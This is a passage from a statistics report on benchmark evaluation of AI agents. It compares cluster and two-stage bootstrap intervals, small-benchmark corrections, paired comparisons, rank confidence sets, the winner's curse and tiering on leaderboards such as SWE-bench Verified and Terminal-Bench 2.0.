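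Another possibility is that a disturbance affects a whole sweep. A slow server might cause time-outs in many scenarios on one night, or the provider might update the model between sweeps. If such disturbances have variance ω², the variance of a one-sweep score is

σ²/N + ω².

Adding scenarios reduces only the first term. Resampling runs within scenarios leaves out nearly all of the second, because it spreads the results from one bad night across many resampled sweeps, where they average out. With disturbances of 5 points, A's one-sweep standard deviation would be 9.1 points instead of 7.6.

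Evaluators can check for a shared disturbance by comparing the spread of the actual sweep scores with the spread predicted from within-scenario variance. This check has little power with three sweeps. Even without a disturbance, the standard deviation of three sweep scores exceeds 1.73 times its expected value 5% of the time, so the usual 5% test would flag A's sweeps only if their scores had a standard deviation of more than 13 points.

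Zhou and colleagues had more data for such checks, with 14 models and five runs per problem. Average pass rates for the five run numbers differed by at most 0.8 points with one prompt and 1.4 with the other, which is compatible with chance. But they had submitted all the requests for a model and prompt as one batch, which the provider could process in any order. The run numbers therefore did not show when each request ran, and the check could not detect drift. They suggest recording when each request runs or interleaving the requests. Alternating configurations A and B throughout the day also ensures that a slow hour affects both.

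## Resampling the scenarios as well as the runs

Redrawing only the runs doesn't show how an agent would do on other tasks, so the artificial data sets for the new-scenario score must contain different scenarios too. Two schemes do this and differ only in how they treat the runs.

The *cluster bootstrap* treats a scenario and its recorded runs as one block, or cluster:

1. Draw N scenarios at random, with replacement, from the N in the benchmark.
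2. Keep all R recorded runs of each drawn scenario. A scenario drawn twice counts twice.
3. Average the N × R results, and repeat the procedure several thousand times.

The *two-stage bootstrap*, also called the hierarchical bootstrap, changes step 2. For each drawn scenario, the program draws R of its recorded runs with replacement. A scenario that passed two of its three runs can therefore contribute zero to three passes each time it is drawn, instead of always two as in the cluster bootstrap.

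Papers on agents use both cluster and two-stage bootstraps, but the name a paper uses doesn't always identify the method. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a study of the software around a model, uses a cluster bootstrap that resamples tasks 5,000 times, keeping all the matched results of each task it draws. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) describes a two-stage scheme but calls it a cluster bootstrap.

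### The variance of each scheme

In the cluster bootstrap, each draw returns one of the observed pass rates q₁, …, q_N with equal probability. The variance of one draw is Σ(qᵢ − mean)²/N, which equals s² × (N − 1)/N, where s² is the sample variance of the pass rates. Averaging N independent draws divides this by N. Since s² has an expected value of τ² + σ²/R,

E[cluster variance] = [(N − 1)/N] × (τ² + σ²/R) / N.

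This is the correct variance for new scenarios, apart from the factor (N − 1)/N. With 20 scenarios, that factor makes the standard deviation 2.5% too small.

The two-stage bootstrap adds the variance from redrawing the runs. For a drawn scenario i this is qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/R, and because resampled runs vary too little by the factor (R − 1)/R, the expected addition to the variance of the score is

[(R − 1)/R] × σ² / (NR).

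But the cluster variance already contains almost all of σ²/(NR). The observed pass rates differ partly because the scenarios differ in difficulty and partly because of noise in the recorded runs, and resampling scenarios reproduces both. The second stage adds run noise again, so with three runs per scenario, the two stages together count it about 1⅔ times.

With a single run per scenario (R = 1), the second stage can only redraw that same run, so the two schemes are identical. They still give the right variance, (τ² + σ²)/N, up to the factor (N − 1)/N.

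For configuration A in the invented example, the standard deviation is 8.8 points with the cluster bootstrap, 9.5 with the two-stage bootstrap, and 9.0 with the formula.

The excess depends on the intraclass correlation ρ. When N is large, the two-stage variance is the correct variance multiplied by

1 + [(R − 1)/R] × (1 − ρ) / [1 + (R − 1)ρ].

Taking the square root gives the excess width of two-stage intervals:

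| Intraclass correlation | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs per scenario | 29% | 15% | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| Five runs per scenario | 34% | 14% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

The two-stage bootstrap draws a scenario's observed success rate, which already includes luck, and simulates runs from it. A faithful imitation of how the data arose would draw the scenario's true success rate instead. The two-stage scheme is attractive because it seems to follow the principle in *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021), which recommends choosing a scheme that imitates how the data arose, and so resampling both levels if a study sampled both schools and the students in them. When individuals are measured repeatedly, *The wild bootstrap for multilevel models* (2015) resamples only the individuals and keeps all their measurements. Repeated runs of one scenario have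 the same structure as repeated measurements of one individual.

### The two simulations that seem to disagree

In July 2026 the job site Indeed published a comparison of the cluster bootstrap and the two-stage bootstrap on its engineering blog. It simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 70% that sorted each input into one of four categories several times. Each setting had 2,000 simulated experiments, with 5,000 resamples per experiment. With 200 inputs and five runs, nominal 95% intervals from the cluster bootstrap contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time. Two-stage intervals contained it 98.9% of the time and were 31% wider.

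The inputs in this simulation hardly differed in difficulty (the intraclass correlation was about 0.025), so even after five runs, run noise made up 89% of the variance of an input's average. For these values, the formula above predicts intervals that are 31% too wide and have 99% coverage, which matches the simulation.

Indeed also tried resampling the inputs and then drawing only one run of each. These intervals always contained the true accuracy but were more than twice as wide as the cluster intervals, because they measure the uncertainty of a single sweep, while the estimate averages five. Another method replaced each input's runs with their most common answer. Its intervals contained the true accuracy 6.7% of the time with three runs and never with five, because it estimates the accuracy of a majority vote. If each answer is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right about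 78% of the time.

Statisticians already knew the advantage of the cluster bootstrap. Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979, and its basic form assumes independent observations. Davison and Hinkley compared the two schemes for grouped data in their 1997 textbook, *Bootstrap Methods and Their Application*, and preferred keeping the groups whole. McCullagh showed in 2000 that resampling again within groups is, in the words of *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), "conservative and unnecessary". Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, describe resampling only the outer level as common practice for repeated measurements. Field and Welsh (2007) found that the two-stage bootstrap produces too much variation, but also that the cluster bootstrap underestimates the variance when there are few groups.

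D'Oro and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their benchmark, DigiWorld, has 387 scenarios in 15 phone apps. Each scenario has many variants, which differ in the details of the request, the stored data, the colour theme and the starting screen. (They call these variants "configurations", but this report uses that word for the agent being ranked.) To test their intervals, they simulated 15 apps with eight scenarios each, 27 variants per scenario and three runs per variant. When they resampled only the runs, the intervals covered the true overall score 17% of the time. Resampling the variants as well raised this to 56%, and adding the scenarios raised it to 95%. They conclude that all the levels are necessary.

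The experiment does not support that conclusion for the runs. It added levels from the bottom up, so it was still resampling runs and variants when it began resampling scenarios. D'Oro and colleagues never tested resampling whole scenarios while keeping all their variants and runs intact. The closest combination, reported in an appendix, resamples scenarios and runs. In a test with homogeneous scenarios, that combination and the full hierarchy both had 100% coverage, but the full hierarchy's intervals were more than twice as wide.

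The published settings are enough to estimate how the untested scheme, drawing whole scenarios within each app, would have done. Within an app, true success rates varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.25 (variance 0.0625). Each scenario had 81 runs, so run noise added at most 0.25/81 = 0.003 to the variance of its average, and differences between variants added even less. Drawing whole scenarios would therefore have captured nearly all the variance, apart from a factor of (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of scenarios in the app. With eight scenarios the factor is 7/8, which makes intervals about 6% too narrow and implies coverage of about 93%. D'Oro and colleagues ran 200 simulated experiments, which gives a coverage estimate near 95% a standard error of 1.5 points. Their test could barely have distinguished the two schemes.

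The simulations don't conflict, because they made different comparisons in different settings. The two schemes that Indeed compared both resample the inputs, and run noise dominated in that setting. D'Oro and colleagues compared resampling the scenarios with leaving them fixed, in a setting where run noise was negligible. Their 17% figure comes from resampling only the runs, which describes the fixed-benchmark score, and checking the result against the new-scenario score. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues with the same mismatch, intervals designed for the fixed set of problems contained the population average in only 12% to 48% of data sets.

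Zhou and colleagues also tested both schemes at intraclass correlations from 0.59 to 0.96, which are more typical of agents than Indeed's 0.025. With 99 problems and five runs, coverage was 93.5% to 94.8% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.9% to 95.6% for the two-stage bootstrap. They chose the two-stage bootstrap because its excess width, at most 4.8%, roughly offsets the slight narrowness of bootstrap intervals with 99 problems.

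DigiWorld also estimates the harm from overconfident intervals. D'Oro and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Gemini 3 Pro on each app, assuming a user deploys whichever model is significantly better under a given method. They defined expected regret as the probability of picking the worse model multiplied by the true gap between the two. Total regret was 9.8% with the usual intervals and 6.0% with the hierarchical bootstrap, which found no significant difference on three of the apps. This measure has no penalty for failing to pick a winner, so a method that never found a significant difference would have zero regret.

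### When there are few scenarios

The cluster bootstrap is least accurate on small benchmarks. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated classifiers that label several texts by each of 5 to 50 people, with an average accuracy of 90% and an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. It tested a correction, explained below, that adds one imaginary person to the data. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, coverage was 91.7% for the corrected cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the corrected two-stage bootstrap. With about three texts each, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was close to 95% with the correction and too low without it, while the corrected two-stage bootstrap's intervals were too wide.

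The two-stage bootstrap did well with 30 texts because two opposite errors nearly cancelled. With 20 groups, the cluster bootstrap's intervals are too narrow for two reasons. Its standard deviation is 2.5% too small, and the intervals don't account for the uncertainty in estimating that standard deviation from only 20 values. The standard remedy for the second problem is to use Student's t distribution, which for 20 groups replaces 1.96 standard errors with 2.09. Correcting both problems requires intervals about 10% wider. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the second stage happens to widen them by 11% when there are 30 texts per person, but by 22% when there are three.

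For A, the second stage adds 8%, which is again close to the correction needed for 20 scenarios. But with 200 scenarios and the same agent, it would still add about 8%, when less than 1% would be needed. Correcting the cluster bootstrap directly is safer. This means multiplying each artificial score's distance from the observed average by √(N/(N − 1)) and by the ratio of the t value to 1.96.

Widening the interval cannot help when the results don't vary. If a configuration passes every run of every scenario, every resample also scores 100% and the interval has zero width. Anglin found that even without groups, intervals near this extreme contain the true rate far less often than they should. With 20 independent results and a true pass rate of 95%, ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true rate only 66% of the time, mainly because 36% of such samples have no failures.

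Anglin's remedy is a *pseudo-count bootstrap*, which adds one imaginary success and one failure to the data before resampling. For grouped data, it adds an imaginary person with one success and one failure. The benchmark equivalent would be a 21st scenario with a 50% pass rate. This would move A's average only from 63.3% to 62.7%, much less than a separate uniform prior for each scenario does.

For a configuration with a perfect score on 20 scenarios, adding the half-passed scenario gives an interval from 92.9% to 100%. This is still too narrow if agents tend to pass or fail a scenario consistently. Suppose an agent would always fail 10% of new scenarios and always pass the rest. Its true score would be 90%, which is outside the interval, but it would have a 12% chance of a perfect score on 20 scenarios. Adding two imaginary scenarios instead, one always passed and one always failed, lowers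 the bottom of the interval to 86.4%.

### Scenarios that share an application

Scenarios are often related. Several may use the same app, code repository or *fixture* (a prepared starting state, such as a mailbox full of test messages). If an agent can't operate an app's date picker, it may fail every scenario that involves a date. Drawing scenarios one by one treats these failures as independent and underestimates the variance. The remedy is to draw whole groups, keeping all the scenarios and runs in each.

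Miller's formula for the standard error in this case first sums, within each group, the differences between the results and the overall average. It then squares these sums, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the total number of results. Grouping the questions by passage raises the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test. The documentation of *evalci* (2026), a Python library for evaluation statistics, cites Miller for a threefold increase from repeated sampling of the same item, but the DROP figure comes from different questions about the same passage.

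*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks models by their research proposals, has 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups made its intervals 11% to 27% wider. The four models kept the same order in all 10,000 resamples.

The variance of the score is multiplied by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, when scenarios come in groups of equal size m and those in the same group have a correlation of ρ. If A's 20 scenarios came from five apps with four scenarios each, and the pass rates within an app had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 1.6 and the standard error would rise from 9.0 to 11.4 points. Even a small correlation matters in large groups. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 12,032 questions of the MMLU-Pro exam benchmark into 14 subjects, an average of 859 per subject. At that size, a correlation of 0.01 multiplies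 the variance by 9.6.

### Which levels to hold fixed

Whether to resample whole groups of scenarios depends on what the score is meant to predict. D'Oro and colleagues hold their 15 apps fixed because they chose them deliberately. They resample scenarios separately within each app and average the app scores, so every app counts equally. The interval applies to new scenarios in the same 15 apps. A company that wants to use the agent in a different app needs an interval that also includes variation between apps.

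Their title refers to an influential paper by Agarwal and colleagues (2021) on agents that learn to play video games. Researchers in that field commonly compared average scores over a few training runs per game, and Agarwal and colleagues showed that the resulting rankings were unreliable. Their standard method resamples the runs within each game and keeps the games fixed. The run-only scheme for the fixed-benchmark score derives from this method. Their software, rliable, can also resample the games.

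In general, the program should hold fixed every level that would stay the same if the benchmark were repeated in the way being considered. It should then resample the highest level that would change, keeping everything under each drawn item. If the repeat would use new scenarios in the same apps, the program draws scenarios within each app and keeps their runs. If it would use new apps, the program draws apps and keeps all their scenarios and runs.

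Resampling apps works badly when there are only a few. Five groups can produce only 126 different resamples, however many the program draws. The bootstrap's standard deviation is also 11% too small, and the interval should use a t value of 2.78 instead of 1.96. Even if the app averages followed a normal curve, a nominal 95% interval would cover the true mean only about 85% of the time. The study of conversational behaviour mentioned above has only five distinct groups in some comparisons. Its two-stage intervals are about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that treat conversations as independent, but neither the extra width nor the number of resamples makes up for having only five groups. An evaluator with so few apps can hold them fixed and report each app's score, or calculate a t interval from the app averages, which will be very wide.

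### Runs as the top level

*GraSP* (2026), a paper on how agents combine skills, reverses the order. Its bootstrap first draws three runs from the three available, where each run covers the whole set of tasks, and then draws tasks separately within each drawn run. The paper's stated reason is that the same tasks recur in every run, so treating the results as independent would understate the variance. But drawing new tasks for each run has the same flaw. The differences in difficulty partly average out over three separate draws, although in reality all three runs share one set of tasks. The expected variance is approximately

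(τ² + σ²)/(NR) + [(R − 1)/R] × σ²/(NR).

This divides the between-scenario variance by NR instead of N. On data like A's, the standard deviation would be about 7.2 points when it should be 9.0.

Resampling sweeps makes sense if some disturbances affect a whole sweep. Scenarios and sweeps are then *crossed*: each result belongs to one scenario and one sweep, and neither level is nested in the other. McCullagh proved that no resampling scheme in a very broad class gives an unbiased variance for crossed data. Owen and Eckles study a practical alternative that draws one set of scenarios and, independently, one set of sweeps, then uses the result for each pair. This method slightly overestimates the variance when differences between scenarios and between sweeps account for most of the variation. In the worst case, when nearly all the variation is specific to single results, the estimate can be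 up to three times the true variance. With only three sweeps, the method would also estimate the sweep effect very unreliably.

### Turning resamples into an interval

The simplest interval is the *percentile interval*, which leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the artificial scores. For A's cluster bootstrap, it runs from 45% to 80%. According to the documentation for the *bootstrap* function in the Python library SciPy, practitioners rarely use this method, but *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, *GraSP* and Indeed's main simulation all use it.

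The *bias-corrected and accelerated* (BCa) interval adjusts the cut-off points if more or less than half of the artificial scores fall below the observed score. It also adjusts them for skewness, which the program estimates by leaving out one scenario at a time. SciPy's bootstrap function uses BCa by default, but it can return "not a number" when all the artificial scores are identical, as they are for a configuration with a perfect score.

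BCa makes little difference to an average pass rate. Indeed found that it did not measurably change coverage for accuracy, but raised coverage by 0.2 to 0.5 points for Cohen's kappa, a nonlinear measure of agreement beyond chance. Anglin found that BCa improved on the percentile interval but still fell short with fewer than 50 independent results and a true rate of 90%.

The *studentized* interval accounts for uncertainty in the standard error itself. For every artificial data set, the program computes the score and its standard error, and then the ratio

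t* = (artificial score − observed score) / artificial standard error.

The 2.5% and 97.5% points of these ratios replace −1.96 and 1.96. The upper point sets the lower end of the interval, and vice versa. With few scenarios, this method usually gives wider intervals than the percentile method. It needs a usable standard error in every resample, so it fails when many resamples contain no variation. SciPy's function does not offer the method.

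When there are few scenarios, the choice of method can affect the verdict. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Its bootstrap drew whole items, so there were only 20 items to resample, even though each had 84 outputs. For one effect on refusals, the 95% percentile interval ran from 0.04 to 1.03, which excludes zero, but the studentized test gave a p-value of 0.062, which is not significant at the 5% level.

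For A, the methods give these 95% intervals for the new-scenario score:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Formula, 1.96 standard errors | 45.7% to 81.0% |
| Formula, 2.09 standard errors (t) | 44.5% to 82.2% |
| Cluster bootstrap, percentile | 45% to 80% |
| Cluster bootstrap, BCa | about 45% to 79% |
| Cluster bootstrap, studentized | about 43% to 81% |
| Wilson, effective number of runs | 43.9% to 79.2% |

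The last row uses a method that Anglin recommends for grouped data. It calculates how many independent runs would give the same standard error as the 60 actual runs, which is μ(1 − μ) divided by the squared standard error. For A this gives 28.6 runs, and an adjustment for having only 20 scenarios reduces that to 25. Using 25 in the Wilson formula avoids the pooling error and keeps the interval between 0% and 100%. In Anglin's simulations, this method had approximately correct coverage with as few as five groups.

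### When the formula is enough

All the intervals in the table are about 35 to 38 points wide, and for A the choice between them matters much less than including variation between scenarios. Miller advises averaging each question's runs and computing the standard error from these averages. This is enough for a plain average with the same number of runs per scenario, provided the scenarios are independent, number at least a few dozen, and don't nearly all have the same result. With only 20 scenarios, using the t value is a worthwhile correction. In Indeed's simulation with 200 inputs and five runs, the formula had coverage of 94.7% and the cluster bootstrap 95.2%, and their intervals were almost equally wide.

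Indeed still recommends the bootstrap as a default because it also works for other measures, such as the average cost of a run, where a few very expensive runs skew the distribution. An evaluator using SciPy should pass it the 20 scenario averages. If SciPy receives the 60 individual results as one list, it will treat them as independent and repeat the pooling error.

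## From score distributions to ranks and ties

Most readers of a leaderboard want to know whether the first-place configuration is really better than the second. They need a paired comparison to judge this, because separate intervals for the two scores don't account for the task difficulty that the configurations share.

### Drawing the same scenarios for every configuration

The *paired bootstrap* applies the cluster bootstrap to all configurations at once. Each draw produces one list of scenarios, and the program records every configuration's score on that list, the differences between the scores, and the configurations' ranking.

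The middle 95% of the recorded differences is a 95% interval for the true difference. A configuration's rank distribution is the share of draws in which it finishes in each place, including first.

The standard error of the difference between two average scores can be calculated directly as √(s²/N), where s² is the sample variance of dᵢ, A's pass rate on scenario i minus B's. In the invented example, A and B passed equally often on ten scenarios. A had one more pass than B on four scenarios and two more on two, while B had one more than A on two scenarios and two more on two. The sample variance of these differences in pass rate is 0.127, so the standard error is √(0.127/20), or 8.0 points.

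Drawing scenarios separately for each configuration would give √(9.0² + 8.9²) = 12.7 points. The paired figure is smaller because

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the pass rates of A and B have a correlation of 0.60. In this example, the covariance term removes 60% of the variance.

The scenarios in the fixed benchmark never change, so pairing has no scenario variation to cancel. The program redraws each configuration's runs independently, and the standard error is √((0.117 + 0.133)/60) = 6.5 points.

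| A minus B | Standard error | 95% interval | A ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenarios, unpaired | 12.7 | −21.5 to 28.2 | 60% of draws |
| New scenarios, paired | 8.0 | −12.3 to 19.0 | 66% of draws |
| Fixed benchmark | 6.5 | −9.3 to 16.0 | 70% of draws |

The shares in the last column come from a normal curve with the corrected standard errors. Without the R/(R − 1) correction, the share for the fixed benchmark would be 74%.

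Pairing also makes run noise more important. Run noise accounts for 24% of the variance of A's new-scenario score but 65% of the variance of the paired difference, because pairing cancels much of the variation in scenario difficulty and none of the noise. With unlimited runs on the same number of scenarios, the paired standard error would fall from 8.0 to 4.7 points.

Zhou and colleagues used a paired two-stage bootstrap to rank their 16 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in 57% of draws, o4-mini in 35% and DeepSeek-R1 in 11% (the shares sum to more than 100% because a tie for first counts for every tied model). Only 3 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking differed at the 95% level, with gaps of about 7 to 8 points. All but one model had a rank interval covering two to four places.

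### Overlapping intervals

Two configurations can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, so the common shortcut of requiring intervals that don't overlap is too strict. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the intervals separate at a gap of 3.9 standard errors, but the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero at 2.8.

For example, the intervals for A and C on new scenarios overlap, at 45.7% to 81.0% and 17.0% to 53.0%. Yet the interval for their difference is 3.1 to 53.6 points, which excludes zero even without pairing. For A and B, the separate intervals would overlap until the gap reached 35 points, while a paired comparison would detect a gap of 16.

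### What the share of draws means

The bootstrap treats the observed gap of 3.3 points as the true gap and measures how often noise would reverse it, so "A leads in 66% of draws" does not mean that A has a 66% probability of being better. If A and B were exactly equal, the share of draws in which A leads would be about equally likely to land anywhere between 0% and 100%. A would then lead in more than 90% of draws in about one experiment in ten.

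The share is close to one minus the p-value of a one-sided test, which is 0.34 here. It matches a Bayesian probability only under a flat prior, which treats a gap of 50 points as being as plausible as a gap of one. If earlier versions of the agent instead suggest a prior for the gap centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the probability that A is better is 59%.

Under the flat prior, A would have about a 62% chance of leading again if the team repeated the whole experiment with new scenarios. This is lower than 66% because the second experiment would have its own noise.

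### Bootstrap ranks near ties

With more than two configurations, bootstrap ranks can be badly overconfident. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, describe five equal competitors. One scores one standard error above its true value by luck, and the others score exactly their true values. Each competitor's rank should average 3 with a variance of 2. In the bootstrap, the lucky competitor's rank averages 1.95 with a variance of 1.4, so its position looks better and more certain than it is.

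Xie, Singh and Zhang (2009) warn in *Confidence Intervals for Population Ranks in the Presence of Ties* that Bayesian rank intervals can also miss their intended coverage when there are ties or near ties.

Suppose 100 configurations are equal, so that all of them share rank 1. A configuration's one-sided 95% bootstrap interval includes rank 1 only if the configuration comes first in at least 5% of draws. The shares of draws in which each configuration comes first add up to 100%, so at most 20 configurations can reach 5%, and the intervals of the other 80 or more miss the true rank. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, prove that coverage, which is correct with only two competitors, tends to zero as the number of tied competitors grows.

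Hall and Miller's remedy is the *m-out-of-n bootstrap*, in which each resample has m observations, fewer than the n in the data. Smaller resamples are noisier, so small gaps that arose by luck matter less and tied competitors swap places more often. In a ranking of 75 Australian schools by exam results, drawing 35.5% of each school's results made the rank intervals 58% longer on average. The method needs m to be large but much smaller than n, which is not possible with 20 scenarios. It can also fail for gaps that are neither very small nor clearly large.

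### Many comparisons at once

Another problem with leaderboards is the number of comparisons. Ten configurations form 45 pairs. If all ten were equal and an evaluator tested each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false difference would be roughly 60%.

The *Bonferroni correction* tests each of the 45 pairs at 0.05/45, which limits the chance of finding any false difference to at most 5%. *Holm's method* gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many differences. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

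A third approach uses the distribution of the largest error among all the pairs. The R package *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) draws random errors for all the scores from a normal distribution with the estimated variances and covariances. It divides the difference in errors for each pair by that pair's standard error and records the largest absolute value. It repeats this many times, and the 95th percentile of the recorded values replaces 1.96. For three configurations with independent and equally precise scores, this percentile is 2.34.

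Some evaluators instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported differences that are false. This is less strict and suits a broad survey of pairs better than a claim about first place.

### Confidence sets for ranks

Mogstad and colleagues turn such intervals into confidence sets for ranks by counting. A configuration's best possible rank is one plus the number of configurations significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of configurations minus the number significantly worse than it.

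On the fixed benchmark, with 2.34 standard errors on each side, the example gives:

| Difference | Estimate | Simultaneous 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A − B | 3.3 | −11.8 to 18.5 |
| A − C | 28.3 | 14.2 to 42.4 |
| B − C | 25.0 | 10.4 to 39.6 |

No configuration is significantly better than A, and only C is significantly worse, so A's rank is 1 or 2. The same holds for B, and C's rank is 3. For new scenarios, the result depends on how strongly C's pass rates correlate with those of A and B. If those correlations are also 0.60, the paired standard errors are about 8 points and the rank sets are the same.

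This method works near ties because it doesn't estimate the distribution of ranks. If all the intervals contain the true differences, every rank set contains the true rank. Mogstad and colleagues also show that when all scores are independent and equally precise, these sets are never larger, and sometimes smaller, than those from checking whether simultaneous intervals for the individual scores overlap.

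The number of comparisons needed depends on the claim. A *marginal* set covers the rank of one configuration chosen in advance, so it needs only the comparisons that involve that configuration. *Simultaneous* sets cover all the ranks at once, so they need every pair. An evaluator who cares only about the top can ask which configurations might be among the best k. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses rank sets of this kind to classify each language model as certainly in the top k, certainly outside it, or unresolved.

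Rank sets can show how uncertain a ranking is. Mogstad and colleagues re-examined a housing experiment in Seattle that helped families move to areas ranked in the top third for children's later income. Based on the rank sets, all but two of the 397 areas could have belonged to the top third.

As with single scores, the range of ranks a model could hold depends on what the evaluator resamples. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on the exam benchmark MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. Each model had only one possible rank when they treated every combination of question and wording as an independent observation. But when they treated the subjects as a sample, several models' possible ranks overlapped, and three models could have been fourth.

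Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest an *indifference margin*, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. With a margin of 2 points, the test is whether one configuration is better by more than 2 points. Without a margin, a very large benchmark can establish an order among models whose differences nobody would notice.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing the highest score favours configurations that had lucky runs. If A and B were equally good on the fixed benchmark and had the same run noise as in the example, their scores would differ by 5.1 points on average, more than the observed 3.3. The higher score would overstate the winner's true score by half of that on average, about 2.6 points. With ten equally good configurations as noisy as A, the average overstatement would be 6.8 points.

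This bias is called the *winner's curse*. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it for 14 benchmarks with an m-out-of-n bootstrap. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, each resample contained 268 tasks. They found the winner of each resample, measured how far its resampled score exceeded its original score, and averaged the excess. They multiplied this average by √(268/500) to scale it to the full benchmark.

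Two configurations shared first place at 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. On the other benchmarks the excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was on a test of 50 tasks.

Xu and colleagues checked the correction by choosing winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error at rank 1 from 2.4 points to 0.7. These figures are for the new-scenario score. On the fixed benchmark, only run noise inflates the winner's score, so the inflation would be smaller.

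*Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that removing the bias from the winner's estimated score usually increases the variance, sometimes so much that a team can no longer tell whether deploying the winner is worthwhile. The correction in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) shrinks as the winner's lead grows, because luck is then less likely to have decided the order.

For a fixed benchmark, a team can avoid the problem by running the winner again and reporting only the new runs. Combining them with the old runs would keep part of the bias. For the new-scenario score, the team would need new scenarios as well.

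### Ties at the top of agent leaderboards

A *tier* is a set of configurations that can't be distinguished with the available data. Assigning tiers requires a rule because these ties can overlap. In the example, unpaired, uncorrected tests on new scenarios separate A from C (2.20 standard errors) but not B from C (1.95) or A from B, so B could share a tier with either A or C.

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) goes down the leaderboard and starts a new tier at each agent that is significantly worse than the current tier's leader. The leader had the best observed score in its tier, so luck probably helped it. Applying Holm's method only to the comparisons actually made does not correct for this. In simulations with ten equal agents, that approach wrongly split them into tiers 11% to 24% of the time.

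They therefore test all pairs together, using a *step-down max-T test*:

1. For each pair, divide the average difference across tasks by its standard error.
2. Shuffle the agents' names separately within each task, recalculate these ratios for all pairs and record the largest. Many shuffles show how large the biggest ratio gets when no agent is better than another.
3. Declare a difference for every pair whose real ratio exceeds the 95% point of those maxima.
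4. Set those pairs aside and repeat with the rest, which now face a lower threshold, until no further pair passes.

With ten equal agents, this test produced a false split in 3% to 6% of simulations, close to the intended 5%.

On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of September 1, 2026, the top ten agents were within 3.6 points of each other and formed a single tier. Two years earlier, the top ten had spanned 19.2 points and three tiers. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed one tier. On both leaderboards, none of the 45 possible pairs of top-ten agents differed significantly. On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, seven of the top ten agents had task-level data. Those seven formed two tiers, but no two neighbours differed significantly.

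The test can find real differences. It would detect a gap of about 6.3 points in four out of five experiments (80% power), and it put each of ten actual leaderboard entries with gaps of 5.7 points in its own tier. In the SWE-bench Verified top ten, however, no two neighbours were more than 1.4 points apart. Each of those ten agents solved 76% to 80% of the tasks, while together they solved 91%, so each agent still had hard tasks left to solve.

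The number of tiers is uncertain. When Dong and colleagues resampled the tasks, the SWE-bench Verified top ten split into two tiers 59% of the time. Resampling adds noise to score gaps that are already noisy, so it probably exaggerates how often the group would split.

Xu and colleagues instead group configurations into tiers when their bootstrap rank intervals share at least one rank. On a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries, the top tier had 13 members with 80% intervals and 24 with 95% intervals. Dong and colleagues found 23 of the top 30 in the first tier. A tier's size is hard to interpret without knowing the method and confidence level.

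Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks with at least five runs each, and its public results include 52,104 runs, but a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks leaves 24 of the 25 neighbouring pairs among 26 agents unresolved. The agents ranked 5 to 13 score between 67% and 62%. Most agents further apart do differ. Among all 325 pairs, 77% differ significantly when the false discovery rate is held at 5%. Treating the runs as independent would halve the width of the confidence intervals and make many close pairs look resolved.

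In the same data, a model's score can vary widely with its scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5's scores span 15 points across four scaffolds, and Claude Haiku 4.5's span 22 points across two. Some of each span is luck, because it is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, but both spans are far larger than the gaps between neighbours near the top.

### Errors that more runs leave in place

More runs narrow the interval around an agent's recorded score, but they don't correct errors in the scoring. Dong and colleagues used stricter tests to recheck solutions that SWE-bench Verified had accepted. These tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted solutions, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2% across the top 30 agents. If two agents at the ends of that range both had a recorded score of 78%, their corrected scores would be 70% and 60%.

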